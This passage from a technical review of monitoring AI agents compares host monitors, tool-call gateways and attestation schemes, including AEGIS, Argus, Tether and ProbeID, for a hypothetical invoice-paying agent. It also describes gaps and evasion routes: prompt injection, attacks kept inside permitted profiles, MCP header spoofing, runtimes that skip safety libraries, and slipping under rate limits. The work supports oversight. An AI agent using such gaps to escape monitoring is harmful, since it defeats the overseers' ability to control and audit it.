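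The card sits on the server's only path to the model. According to a later post by NVIDIA (2026), a gateway on the card decrypts the agent's traffic and compares each request with written rules. Other software on the card reads the host's memory from outside. According to NVIDIA's documentation, this software can report new processes, network connections and SHA-256 digests, among other things. A rule can combine both sources, for instance by letting only a container with an approved digest reach the model.

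NVIDIA says that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds. It also advertises threat detection "up to 1,000x faster than software-only agentless approaches" and rule enforcement at up to 800 gigabits per second. "Agentless" here refers to tools that inspect a machine without installing anything on it, so the comparison doesn't show how Sentry would perform against an eBPF monitor, which runs on the machine.

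The invoice company rents its server, so the cloud provider would presumably own and run the card. The provider could then see much of what a TEE is meant to hide from it. If the virtual machine's memory is encrypted, though, a card that reads ordinary memory would probably reveal little.

### AEGIS: comparing actions with a profile

*Attestation is All You Need* describes AEGIS, a system that turns kernel records into signed evidence. Its designers built it for scientific computing clusters, where many users share storage and a scheduler called Slurm assigns their jobs to machines. They are concerned about an agent that has valid credentials but follows instructions an attacker has hidden, for example in a shared data file. The cluster has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to its model, and the agent can leak data through that connection.

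Each agent gets a behaviour profile, which lists what its task permits. If the invoice company used AEGIS, the profile might contain

- the folders the agent may read and write, and how much data it may read,
- the addresses it may contact, and how much it may send,
- the programs it may start,
- limits on running time, memory and machines,
- whether it may share files with other agents.

A user can write the profile by hand, start from a template, or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and binds it to the Slurm job number so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one. Checking then runs in a loop.

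1. On each machine, an eBPF program hooks the six calls in the table above and keeps running totals of bytes and connections.
2. Once a second by default, a collector puts the access log, the totals and a digest of the process's state into an evidence bundle, signs it and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier issues random challenges to prevent delayed reporting.
3. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile and gives one of five verdicts, from compliant to critical violation.
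4. It also adds the file and network accesses to a graph that covers every agent on the cluster. If one agent writes to a path and another reads from it within a set time, the verifier raises an alert for a possible covert channel.
5. It records the decision in a log where a chain of digests links the entries, so later tampering is detectable.

The graph is meant to detect attacks split between two agents. For example, one agent copies confidential data into a shared folder and the other sends it out, but neither action looks suspicious alone.

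The response depends on how serious the violation is.

| Verdict | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor violation | Slow the job down by limiting its processor time and memory |
| Moderate violation | Remove its access to shared storage |
| Severe violation | Suspend the job |
| Critical violation | End the job and revoke its credentials |

AEGIS assumes that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are trustworthy. This assumption suits a cluster whose operators run all three. An outsider such as the bank would also want evidence that the approved collector was running, for instance from the boot log and IMA record.

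### What the AEGIS tests show

The researchers ran four kinds of attack on a real server. In three of them, the malicious instructions came from a shared data file, a temporary folder that several users' jobs could write to, or a tampered tool. In the fourth, several agents cooperated to leak data. AEGIS detected every attack in all three runs of each. Detection took about half a second because the researchers launched each attack midway through a one-second interval.

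By then, 50 to 519 bytes had typically left the machine, a small amount but enough for a password or an access key. AEGIS limits the damage from an attack but, as its designers acknowledge, does not prevent the first step.

Twelve detections in 12 trials is a small sample. If the trials were independent, the true detection rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence, or as low as 37% for a single attack detected in three out of three trials. The choice of attacks is probably a bigger concern than chance, since a scripted attack tends to give the same result every time. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, and the tests don't show how AEGIS would perform against an attacker who knew the profile and tried to stay within it.

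The comparison with other defences has a similar weakness, because the researchers built those defences as part of their own test software. On simulated versions of the same four attacks, a filter for network leaks, a file-auditing system and a strict sandbox each detected two, and a system that analysed each agent's behaviour separately detected none. A well-configured commercial product might do better.

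AEGIS was also tested with parts removed one at a time, again in simulation. Removing any one of its volume limits, its check for sensitive files, its links between agents or its list of known malicious instructions made it miss exactly one of the four attacks, so detection fell from 100% to 75%. With only rules about file paths, it detected none. The 75% figures follow from the design, because each of the four special checks matched one attack. They show that every check does something, but not how much it would add against a varied set of attacks.

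The list of known instructions is off by default, so the default version would miss the tampered tool in this simulation. On the real server, AEGIS caught that attack through its rules on sensitive files and outgoing data.

To look for false alarms, the researchers simulated six legitimate workflows with 42 actions in total, some of them close to the profile's limits. AEGIS raised no alerts. If each action has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, and the actions are independent, the chance of seeing none is

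*(1 − p)⁴²*

This is 5% when *p* is about 0.07, so the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate of about 7%, or 34 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 500 actions a day. Actions in the same workflow share a profile and a purpose, so they aren't independent. If each workflow counts as a single observation, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 39% on the share of workflows with a false alarm.

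AEGIS slows agents only slightly in most settings. In worst-case tests that only repeated one system call, monitoring added 24% to the time for opening files, 28% for reading them and 4% for connecting to the network. In simulations of ten agents, the slowdown ranged from 0.3% for jobs that mainly calculate to 3.9% for jobs that mainly read and write. Cui and colleagues measured 0.2% to 3.5% for their own monitor on real machines with complete workloads. The invoice agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so its users probably wouldn't notice the slowdown.

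None of the six hooks covers deleting or renaming a file, so a Python script could delete a folder of invoices and the deletion itself wouldn't trigger any of them. Programs can also move data with other calls, or map a file into memory and read it without calling `read`. Adding hooks would close many of these gaps but add some overhead.

The dependence on the profile is harder to fix. The invoice agent's profile has to allow the bank's address because the agent's job is to pay invoices. A hijacked agent that paid a fraudulent invoice would use permitted programs and a permitted connection, and send an ordinary amount of data. The AEGIS paper treats omissions like this as a policy problem rather than a flaw in the verifier, and recommends reviewing the profiles where security matters most. But a reviewer can't fix this problem by tightening the list of addresses, because genuine and fraudulent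 payments both connect to the bank's address.

### A larger test with live agents

Argus, the monitor from Kashyap and colleagues, bases the agent's permissions on the user's request instead of a prepared profile. If the user asks the agent to summarise a file, the agent may read that file but not delete it. Argus pauses risky operations, such as connecting to an unknown address, before they take effect. It uses fixed rules to decide the easy cases and a small language model to decide the others. If it rejects an operation, Argus kills only the process responsible and lets the agent try another way.

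Argus was tested on 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones, with live agents running real commands. Each scenario ran five times, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at least once. Success was judged by a trace the attack would leave, such as a particular file, and not by Argus's own alerts.

| Model | Attacks that failed without Argus | Attacks that failed with Argus | False alarms |
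|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7% | 61.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 72.1% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.2% | 63.1% | 27.9% |

Argus helped every model, but its results fell far short of the perfect scores AEGIS achieved on four attacks. It did best when an attack started an unusual program or contacted a suspicious address. When the attack looked like ordinary work, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, only 20% to 47% of attempts failed for three of the models. For Claude Opus 4.7, 100% failed, but mostly because the model itself refused the malicious instructions.

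The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 28% with the same monitor and settings. An overseer therefore can't assume that a rate measured with one model, or with scripted actions as in the AEGIS test, will hold for another agent.

### Tether: from system calls to meaningful actions

The same command can be harmless at one time and harmful at another. Suppose the invoice agent uploads summary.txt, which contains nothing private, to an outside website. It then copies the suppliers' bank details into the file and runs the same command again. A monitor that judges each command separately has to allow both uploads or block both.

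*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by tracking where data has been. It handles each command in four steps.

1. It runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, so any changes are provisional. A proxy holds outgoing network requests.
2. It records the system calls and keeps a list of the files that each process has read, including data that reached it from other processes.
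3. It translates the calls into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy, delete and upload. If a process writes to a file after reading one other file, that counts as a copy. If it sends data over the network after reading local files, that counts as uploading each of them.
4. It compares the actions with a policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

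The policy works with labels, for instance Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Let σ(f) be the label of file *f*, let *T* be the most restrictive label among the data the agent has seen, and let ⊔ mean the more restrictive of two labels. Leaving aside a refinement for the labels of folders, the main rules are

*read f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f)*

*copy f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f)*

*upload g: allowed only if T ⊔ σ(g) is no higher than the destination's limit*

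In the example, summary.txt starts as Public, so the first upload goes through. Copying the bank details into it makes it Sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. Tether would still block it if the data first passed through five temporary files, because the label follows each copy. *T* stays Public throughout because the model never saw the bank details, so the agent can still upload harmless files.

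System calls don't show what a process did with the data it read, so if a program reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats the second as a copy of the first, even if they are unrelated. A search command that opens every file in a folder counts as reading all of them, which can lead to blocks the user didn't want.

#### What the proofs cover

Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved some properties of every policy: adding permissive rules cannot override a denial, the order of the rules doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. For the 24-rule policy in their experiments, they also proved seven specific guarantees, one of which is that Secret data never reaches an outside server. These proofs have the form

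*for every sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ that the policy allows, the resulting state is not bad*

and hold for sequences of any length. Testing could never establish that.

However, the proofs assume that Tether translates system calls into the right actions, which nobody has proved. The researchers instead tested the translation with randomly generated file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get past the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers fixed the bugs it exposed, one of which involved hard links (second names for the same file). This result is encouraging, but it covers only ten tasks and one attacking model.

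#### Accuracy and cost

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two public benchmarks, in which agents do software work and sometimes pursue a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands before they run.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
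| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

Other people designed these attacks, so this is stronger evidence than the AEGIS results. But the 344 runs are only those in which Tether could follow every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other need a monitor that understands content, for example because the agent wrote malicious code into a file it was allowed to edit. A further 36% and 72% involved background processes or databases. Tether can block these outright but can't follow the data through them, and a company whose agents need a database could hardly block it.

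The researchers also refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces and correcting rules that blocked too much, so a company using a new policy on its own tasks would probably see a false-alarm rate above 4.7%. Even at 4.7%, if one run in a thousand were an attack, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for every harmful one. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected system files that the agent had not been asked to make, and some overseers might want to know about those anyway.

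Sistla and colleagues give no figure for Tether's overhead, but they say their tracing tool, strace, noticeably slowed the experiments, and they suggest replacing it with something faster such as eBPF. The prototype decrypts web traffic only for the imitation servers used in the test. To use it on the invoice agent, the company would need a proxy that could decrypt the agent's traffic with the bank and the model provider. Even then, an agent that put the wrong account number into an otherwise permitted payment would break none of Tether's rules.

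## What can be seen in an agent's messages and tool calls?

A gateway between the invoice agent and its tools can record which supplier the agent paid and how much, details that a host monitor usually cannot record. The gateway can also count calls and refuse them. But it records only the messages that the agent and the tools send each other, so an overseer needs other evidence of who the caller is, what it is running, and whether the tool still behaves as it did when someone approved it.

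### One tool call, field by field

When the model outputs a tool call to pay a supplier €4,800, the agent runtime sends the payment tool an HTTP request with a few short headers and a longer body. The table shows the main fields of the request and the bank's reply, with invented values. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) defines the headers, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines most of the other fields.

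| Field | Example | What a gateway can record from it |
|---|---|---|
| `Mcp-Method` header | tools/call | The agent is calling a tool, rather than asking for a list of tools |
| `Mcp-Name` header | submit_transfer | Which tool |
| `id` | 42 | Which reply belongs to this request |
| `arguments` | Supplier's name, account number, 480000 cents | What the agent asked the tool to do |
| `clientInfo` | invoice-agent 2.3 | The name and version the caller gives itself |
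| `traceparent` (optional) | A long code | Which larger job the call belongs to |
| `content` in the reply | "Transfer accepted" | What the tool's server answered |
| `isError` in the reply | false | Whether the tool reported a failure |

None of the standard fields holds the time, so the gateway adds it from its own clock.

The headers repeat values from the body, so a gateway can sort and count calls without reading the body. But a gateway that reads only headers depends on the tool server to check that they match the body. A compromised runtime could put a harmless tool's name in the header and `submit_transfer` in the body. The specification requires a server that processes the body to reject calls where the two differ. If the bank's server skipped this check, it would make the transfer while the gateway recorded a harmless call.

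A server's developer can also have particular arguments copied into headers. These can be text, whole numbers or true-or-false values, but not numbers with a decimal point. The specification advises against copying passwords or personal data, because every server along the route can read the headers.

The gateway needs a credential such as an access token to record the caller reliably, since anyone can write any name in `clientInfo`. Systems behind the tool may have even less information. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of caller identity in MCP, points out that back-end systems deal only with the tool server. The supplier database's log would therefore show a query from the supplier tool, but not which agent asked for it.

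Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of unsuccessful call. If the tool doesn't exist or the request is malformed, the server returns an error code. If the bank rejects the account number, the reply looks like an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. If the bank requires confirmation first, it requests more input, and the runtime sends the call again with the answer and a new `id`. An overseer who counted every request as a payment would count a confirmed payment twice. When the gateway refuses a call, only the gateway and the runtime can record the refusal, because the bank never receives the request.

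The calls made for one invoice also need a common label. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution that used agents to check customers' identities. Its MCP logs were good enough for debugging, but an auditor who started from a case number could not reliably find the tool calls behind the decision. The institution then required every call to carry the case number in a header, and its auditors could then reconstruct the whole chain of calls. This required updating older tools so that every tool accepted the number and passed it on.

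### Gateway records and the runtime's own log

Companies can choose from many existing gateways. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven, including products from AWS and LiteLLM, and sorts them into two types. A flattened gateway merges the tools of all servers into one list and adds the server's name to each tool's name, so an auditor who compares its records with the bank's has to allow for the changed names. A hierarchical gateway keeps the tools grouped by server and gives the agent special tools for finding the others.

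The agent runtime can log things that never reach a tool gateway, such as the system prompt, the model's replies and the shell tool's commands. But an overseer can trust this log only as much as it trusts the runtime. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) lists three ways that code in the agent's process can defeat a safety library running there: skipping the library, replacing its functions, or changing its verdict before anything acts on it. The same methods would work against a logging library.

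A gateway avoids this problem if it runs as a separate program, under an account the agent cannot use. However, some tools run on the agent's machine and exchange messages with it through a pipe instead of the network, as the invoice agent's mail tool might. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a proxy for such tools.

1. The proxy starts the tool server itself, after removing the signing keys from the settings that the server inherits. A compromised tool then cannot use those keys to forge records.
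2. It passes messages between the agent and the tool, and signs a receipt for each call.
3. It adds the receipt to a log in which digests link each entry to the earlier ones. A checking program rejects the log if someone has altered or reordered entries.
4. If the tool returns an unusual error, the proxy records that the call ran but did not succeed, so the agent cannot cite it as proof of a finished job.

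An overseer can compare the gateway's log with the runtime's. If the gateway recorded three transfers and the runtime logged two, the runtime's log is incomplete or false. If the runtime logged a transfer that the gateway did not, the call may have failed before reaching the gateway or bypassed it.

The operator also has to decide how much of each call to keep. Son's gateway stores a digest of the arguments, which keeps bank details out of the log but prevents an auditor from reading the amount of a transfer. If the company produces the original arguments, the auditor can check them against the digest.

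### How many calls are too many?

A hijacked agent may call its tools unusually often, for instance to copy a whole supplier register. MCP requires tool servers to limit the rate of calls. A gateway can count the calls from their headers alone (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The simplest limit counts calls in each clock minute. If the alarm is set at 12 calls, an agent could make 11 just before a minute ends and 11 just after, or 22 within seconds, without raising it. A *sliding window* counts the calls in the previous 60 seconds and would catch this. A *budget* limits the total over a longer period, such as €100,000 of transfers a day.

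Son's gateway uses another method, the *token bucket*, in which a token is a permit for one call. The bucket holds up to *b* permits and gains *r* new ones per second, so in any *t* seconds the agent can make at most

*b + r × t*

calls. The limits can differ by tool, for example ten web requests a second but only one shell command.

#### A worked alarm

Suppose the invoice agent makes 5 calls a minute on average, day and night, and the gateway raises an alarm if it counts 12 or more in a minute. If the calls arrive independently and at a steady rate, the number in a minute, *N*, follows a Poisson distribution:

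*P(N = k) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!*

Here *λ* is the average number of calls per minute and e is about 2.718. The chance of an alarm in any one minute is the sum of the probabilities for 12 or more calls, and a day has 1,440 minutes.

| Average calls a minute | Chance of 12 or more in a minute | Alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (normal) | 0.55% | 8 |
| 6 | 2.0% | 29 |
| 10 | 30% | 437 |

An agent behaving normally would trigger about eight false alarms a day. If the gateway rechecked the sliding window after every call instead of once a minute, the count would rise from 11 to 12 about 59 times a day, although many of those crossings would come close together.

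An intruder who doubled the number of calls would soon trigger the alarm, but one who leaked data through one extra call a minute for half an hour would have a 54% chance of not triggering it. Any alarm would look like the eight false ones.

Counting calls over a longer period makes an intruder's extra calls easier to detect. An hour normally has about 300 calls, and one extra call a minute raises this to 360. An alarm set at 350 calls an hour would go off in about 71% of the hours with extra calls and cause only about two false alarms a month. But the intruder could make up to 60 extra calls before the hour's count was complete.

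#### Why bursts break the model

Agents rarely make calls independently. The invoice agent might make ten calls within a few seconds of receiving an invoice and then wait for the next one. If an invoice arrives every two minutes on average, the agent still averages 5 calls a minute. But whenever two invoices arrive in the same minute, it makes 20 calls and sets off the alarm. If the invoices themselves arrive independently, the chance of two or more in a minute is

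*1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%*

which gives about 130 false alarms a day instead of eight. Raising the threshold above 20 would remove most of them, but an intruder could then make many more calls in a quiet minute.

A limit tied to the job would suit this agent better. If every call carries the invoice number, the gateway can allow one transfer per invoice, however quickly the invoices arrive. This rule would still allow a single payment to the wrong account.

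### ATI: checking the caller as well as the call

Nguyen and Husain's ATI system, discussed in an earlier section, has five parts and combines message checks with evidence about the agents.

1. *Identity.* The caller signs each request with a private key. Its identifier is a digest of the matching public key, so it cannot pick another agent's identifier.
2. *Trust.* An organisation in the federation must have issued the caller's certificate, and the certificate must be in date and not revoked. Each organisation can vouch only for its own agents.
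3. *Attestation.* The agent's model, one selected tool and a digest of its system prompt must match the approved versions.
4. *Policy.* Rules examine every database read and write. They forbid writes requested by another organisation, repeats of a transaction already processed, and bulk reads of financial-aid records.
5. *Accountability.* A signed log records each allowed action. This part blocks nothing, but it flags any request that reads private data from two offices.

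The simulation had eight organisations with five agents each, built on six agent frameworks, but the attacks involved only two organisations. Nguyen and Husain wrote each attack in five ways and ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of attempts stopped just before and just after the researchers switched on the relevant part.

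| Attack | Relevant part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | Identity | 20% | 100% |
| Certificate from an unknown authority | Trust | 56% | 100% |
| Compromised partner organisation | Trust | 37% | 93% |
| Expired certificate | Trust | 54% | 100% |
| Certificate issued for another organisation's agent | Trust | 75% | 100% |
| Replaced model | Attestation | 0% | 100% |
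| Replaced tool | Attestation | 81% | 100% |
| Edited system prompt | Attestation | 27% | 100% |
| Repeated transaction | Policy | 15% | 75% |
| Unauthorised write to another organisation | Policy | 16% | 71% |

The policy rules fell short of 100% because each looks for a particular kind of call. The rule against repeats, for example, searches for a transaction number, which some models left out.

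The other four attacks had no effective check. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads, was stopped 51% of the time without ATI and 52% with it. Results varied widely between models, with two never resisting it and another resisting it 93% of the time. The remaining three attacks were a staff member's bulk export, an agent told to steal another office's data, and a request that combined private data from two offices. The last was flagged for review in the log, but a rule against it would also have blocked legitimate work.

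Across all 14 attacks, ATI raised the average share stopped from 43% to 84%. A list with more prompt injection would have given a lower figure. The average also includes some inferred values, because the researchers tested the expired certificate, the misissued certificate and the edited prompt only without ATI and with the relevant part switched on. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the average rose from 40% to 80%.

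Results for attacks that no part addressed varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between configurations, so smaller differences mean little. All five models are old, and several are small. A current model would probably refuse more of these attacks unaided, which would reduce the benefit of the checks. The checks on keys and digests would give the same result whichever model was running.

ATI had little effect on ordinary work. The agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without it and 92% with it, over 90 trials each, and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request. However, someone could delete the latest log entries without being detected.

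In the experiment, an organisation checked the configuration of its own agent, but the bank would most need to check an agent that belongs to someone else. The researchers' separate software package is meant for this. It compares the caller's signed report with a token in which the caller's organisation lists the approved model, tools and prompt digest, but it still relies on the caller's host to report accurately.

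### Admitting a tool server

A tool's name and description come from its server, and a malicious server can copy both. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that the program running the agent check each server before using it.

1. The server publishes a signed document with its identity, its version and the most sensitive class of data it may handle.
2. The agent's side checks the signature against a fixed list of trusted keys. It also checks that the key's owner may vouch for that class of data, and that the class is high enough for the job.
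3. If the document names particular web addresses, the server's address must be among them.
4. The agent's side keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server, and refuses any other tool before sending anything.
5. It records each decision in a log that reveals later changes.

The invoice company could allow the bank's server but only its `submit_transfer` tool. A hijacked agent could then not add a new payee, even if the server offered a tool for it.

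Metere's company, Enclawed, uses the scheme in its own agent software. Public tool servers do not yet publish such documents, so for Google's Gmail server the software relies on a file that Enclawed signs itself.

In one test, a language model tried to get past the list with 27,025 different invented tool names and 14,378 forged documents. The software rejected them all, which was almost certain in advance because it accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. A smaller set of attacks was more informative because it exposed a flaw in how an earlier version tied documents to web addresses. Metere then fixed the flaw.

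Admission shows who vouches for a server, but not whether its tools have changed since. If the developer of postmark-mcp had signed both the harmless and the malicious version with the same trusted key, both would have passed admission. Metere leaves later changes to a separate monitor.

### Has the tool changed?

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a tool by its replies, much as black-box tests identify a model. When an overseer approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 test requests and stores the replies, leaving out fields such as timestamps. Later it repeats some of the requests and refuses the tool if the new replies differ too much from the stored ones.

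The researchers also used stored requests to monitor 59 real tools on 16 public servers. They repeated the requests 11 times over 11 weeks, and 7 tools changed by more than their normal variation even though the servers' recorded versions stayed the same.

| Tools that changed | Apparent cause |
|---|---|
| Three weather tools | New weather data |
| One tool that recommends AWS documentation | A change in the online service behind it, for an unknown reason |
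| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | Reinstalling the same version brought in a different version of a library, which changed the error messages |

None of these changes appears malicious, but they show that an overseer who checks only a tool's version number can miss a change that comes from an online service the tool depends on or from a library it loads without a fixed version.

If a changed tool answers a share *φ* of requests differently, the chance that *m* random test requests include at least one of them is

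*1 − (1 − φ)ᵐ*

If a replacement tool changes one answer in 20, 32 requests have an 81% chance of producing at least one different reply. One different reply may not justify a refusal, though, because a genuine tool's replies can also vary. With ProbeID's original cautious threshold, replacements that changed one answer in 20 passed for 14 of 22 local tools, even when ProbeID used every stored request. More sensitive statistical tests refused every replacement that differed measurably from the original, but the researchers designed these tests after seeing the first results.

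They also tested ProbeID with a working agent. They replaced the agent's tool servers with altered ones that returned wrong values, and gave it 16 tasks. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it. All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour. One of these tools calculates a property of a stored table of numbers, but the test requests named tables that did not exist, so the genuine and altered versions returned the same error message.

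The benchmark rated every task a success, even those with wrong values, so a company that tracked only task completion would have missed the errors. ProbeID refused no genuine tool in this test, but each check took about 500 requests. In a single run that required exact matches, 32 requests per check protected the agent about as well, with wrong values in 8 tasks.

For the invoice agent, the method would suit the supplier tool, which only looks up information. Testing the payment tool would send real money unless the bank provided a test copy, and the copy might not match the live server. ProbeID also compares only replies. The malicious version of postmark-mcp copied emails to an outside address, and if its replies looked normal, ProbeID would have passed it.

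### Does an agent keep to its declared job?

In Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, each agent also publishes a card listing its skills, which other agents use to decide where to send work. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source program that tests whether an agent behaves as its card describes. It generates three kinds of request, illustrated below for an agent that pays supplier invoices.

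| Kind of request | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Pay invoice 1043" | Use its usual tools |
| Out of scope | "Book me a flight to Lisbon" | Decline, without using a tool |
| Near miss | "How much did this supplier charge us last year?" | Decline, although the subject is familiar |

A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it keeps to the card. If the overseer has access to the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent called. It halves the score if the agent used a declared tool on a request it should have declined. A single call to an undeclared tool reduces the agent's overall score to zero.

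Tool-call records reveal when an agent has called a tool it never declared, even if it then politely declines the request. They also reveal when an agent hasn't called a tool it needed. In Red Hat's example, a weather agent answers a question about Tokyo from general knowledge without looking up the current weather.

Red Hat reports that agents overstep most often on near misses, but gives no overall success or false-alarm rates. AgentTrust tests only single exchanges, and the model that scores the replies may miss the same problems the agent does. An agent with dozens of tools may also use some so rarely in normal use that the test misses them. If the agent's runtime supplies the tool records, it could be set up to leave calls out, so a gateway's records would be stronger evidence.

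### What a deeper check costs

A gateway can apply simple rules almost instantly, but it may need a language model to work out what a call would do. Son measured both approaches in a gateway built into the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system.

| Check on each call | Time |
|---|---|
| Do the arguments have the right format? | 0.10 microseconds |
| May this agent use this tool? | 1.15 microseconds |
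| Is it within its rate limit? | 0.02 microseconds |
| Do the arguments contain a known attack phrase? | 7.50 microseconds |
| Does the call break one of 12 fixed rules? | 1.83 microseconds |
| Adding the decision to the log | 0.73 microseconds |
| Does a language model consider the call dangerous? | 358 milliseconds |

The model check takes roughly 30,000 times as long as everything else combined, which takes about 11 microseconds. Son kept the check fairly short by not having the model write an explanation. The gateway prompts the model to judge whether the call is dangerous and reads the probabilities of the two possible answers. It blocks the call if the probability of "dangerous" is above 90%, and allows it with a warning between 70% and 90%.

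The 358-millisecond figure comes from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model running on a desktop processor under an ordinary operating system. On Anima OS, with different prompts and slower prompt processing, the check averaged 2.6 seconds.

Son tested the gateway on 101 tool calls, of which 37 were dangerous. It blocked 30 of the dangerous calls with every check on, compared with 10 when the model check was off. Son's accuracy scores imply that the gateway blocked nine of the 64 harmless calls in both cases, so the model check added no false alarms. The search for attack phrases, the slowest of the simple checks, did not improve the results on this set. Son wrote and labelled the test calls, so the gateway might do worse on calls from real agents.

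The model check also missed a command that would have hidden every file in a website's folder, because the command looked like routine renaming. A fraudulent transfer could be just as hard to recognise. A model given only the tool's name and arguments could not check whether €4,800 was going to the right account. The gateway would also have to supply the invoice and the supplier's registered bank details.

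The prototype runs one model check at a time and can handle about 2.8 calls per second. That is plenty for one invoice agent making 5 calls a minute, but 34 such agents would exceed it, and bursts would cause queues with fewer agents. A faster processor would help. The company could also reserve the model check for transfers, or apply it to a sample of other calls.

It would also have to decide what happens when the checking model is unavailable. Son's gateway blocks every tool call in that case, so a fault in the model would stop the company from paying any invoices.

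## What does each level miss, and what do both miss?

Host records show what software ran on a machine and what it did there, while message records show what the agent asked its tools to do. An overseer with both can check one against the other and often trace a tool call to the files it changed. But neither record covers what happens on other people's servers or reveals much about why the agent acted.

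### The two levels side by side

The table applies the previous sections to the invoice agent. It assumes the company has set up its host measurements well and put one gateway between the agent and its tools and another between the agent and its model.

| Property | What the host can show | What messages can show | What the overseer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program files (binaries) | A digest of each program as it loads | Nothing | The kernel, the TPM and the list of approved digests |
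| Container image | A digest of the image as shipped | Nothing | Whoever built and approved the image |
| Prompt and settings | A digest of each file the runtime reads, but not of text kept in a database | The finished prompt, on its way to the model | The measurement rules, or the model gateway |
| Model | Digests of the weights, if the model runs on this host | A model name, patterns across many answers, or a signed receipt | The model provider, or the maker of its TEE |
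| Tool identity | Digests of tools that run on this host | The server's signed documents, and its replies to test requests | Whoever holds the server's key |
| Call arguments | Usually nothing, because of encryption | The full arguments | The tool gateway |
| Call rate | Connections and bytes, but not separate calls | A count of calls to each tool | That no route bypasses the gateway |
| File and network effects | Every effect on this machine that the monitor covers | Only what the tool reports | The kernel and the monitor |
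| Purpose | Nothing directly | The user's request, and any reasons the model gives | The model's account of its own reasons |

Each level can test some of the assumptions behind the other. For example, the gateway's count of transfers is complete only if the agent has no other route to the bank. The host records network connections, so its records would show a connection from the container directly to the bank's address, bypassing the gateway.

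Messages can also fill gaps in the file measurements, which miss a payment limit that the company keeps in a database. The runtime normally sends the finished prompt to the model with each request, so the model gateway can compute a digest of the text that the model received. This requires the company to let the gateway read every invoice.

### A script that deletes files

The invoice agent's disk is nearly full, and the model calls the shell tool to run a script named tidy.py. Company policy allows the agent to run Python scripts, so the request goes through. The shell tool runs inside the container, where the tool gateway can't observe it, but the model gateway records the request as part of the model's reply.

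| Time | Model gateway | Host monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 14:20:03 | The model asks for the shell tool to run tidy.py | The runtime starts a shell, which starts the approved Python interpreter |
| 14:20:04 | No entry | Python reads tidy.py and deletes 214 files from the invoice archive |
| 14:20:05 | The runtime sends the model the script's output, "Done" | The Python process ends |

From the gateway's entries alone, this looks like routine housekeeping. The host's entries show the lost files if the monitor has a hook for deletions. The tested version of AEGIS does not have one. Tether would recognise the deletions and could refuse them if its policy protected the archive.

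Even together, the entries don't explain why the agent deleted the invoices. The table would look the same whether a member of staff had asked the agent to remove duplicates, the script contained the wrong folder name, or an email carried a hidden instruction to destroy the archive.

Fuller logs can narrow the possibilities. If the model wrote tidy.py itself, the model gateway has the script's text, and a reviewer can check it for the wrong folder name. Earlier messages show whether anyone asked for a clean-up and which emails the model had read. The model may also have given a reason just before the call, such as "removing duplicates to free space", but a model following a planted instruction might write the same thing.

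### A database on another server

The supplier tool runs on the purchasing department's server. When the agent looks up a supplier, the tool should read the bank details from the register and return them. Someone in purchasing installs an altered version that also replaces the supplier's account number in the register.

The agent's host records an encrypted connection and a short reply. The tool gateway records an ordinary lookup, with the supplier's name as its argument and an account number in the reply. The write to the database happens on a machine that neither observes. When the agent next pays this supplier, it looks up the account number and sends the money to the false one. A rule that compared each payment with the register would approve the transfer, because the register contains the false number.

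A similar gap exists when the tool is honest. If the agent calls a tool that is meant to update the register and gets the reply "updated", the gateway records that the tool reported a change, but the change may not have happened. To confirm the change, the overseer needs the database's own log or a host record from the purchasing department, and a way to match either one to the agent's call.

### Matching records by process, time and request

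On a single machine, the overseer can start with the process tree. The kernel records which process started which, so the overseer can trace the Python process that deleted the invoices back through the shell to the agent runtime. But Linux reuses process numbers, so a record that relies on the number alone may attribute an action to a later, unrelated program. One version of the monitor by Cui and colleagues stores its data under process numbers and has to clear each entry when the process ends. The other attaches the data to the kernel's own record of the process, and the kernel removes both together.

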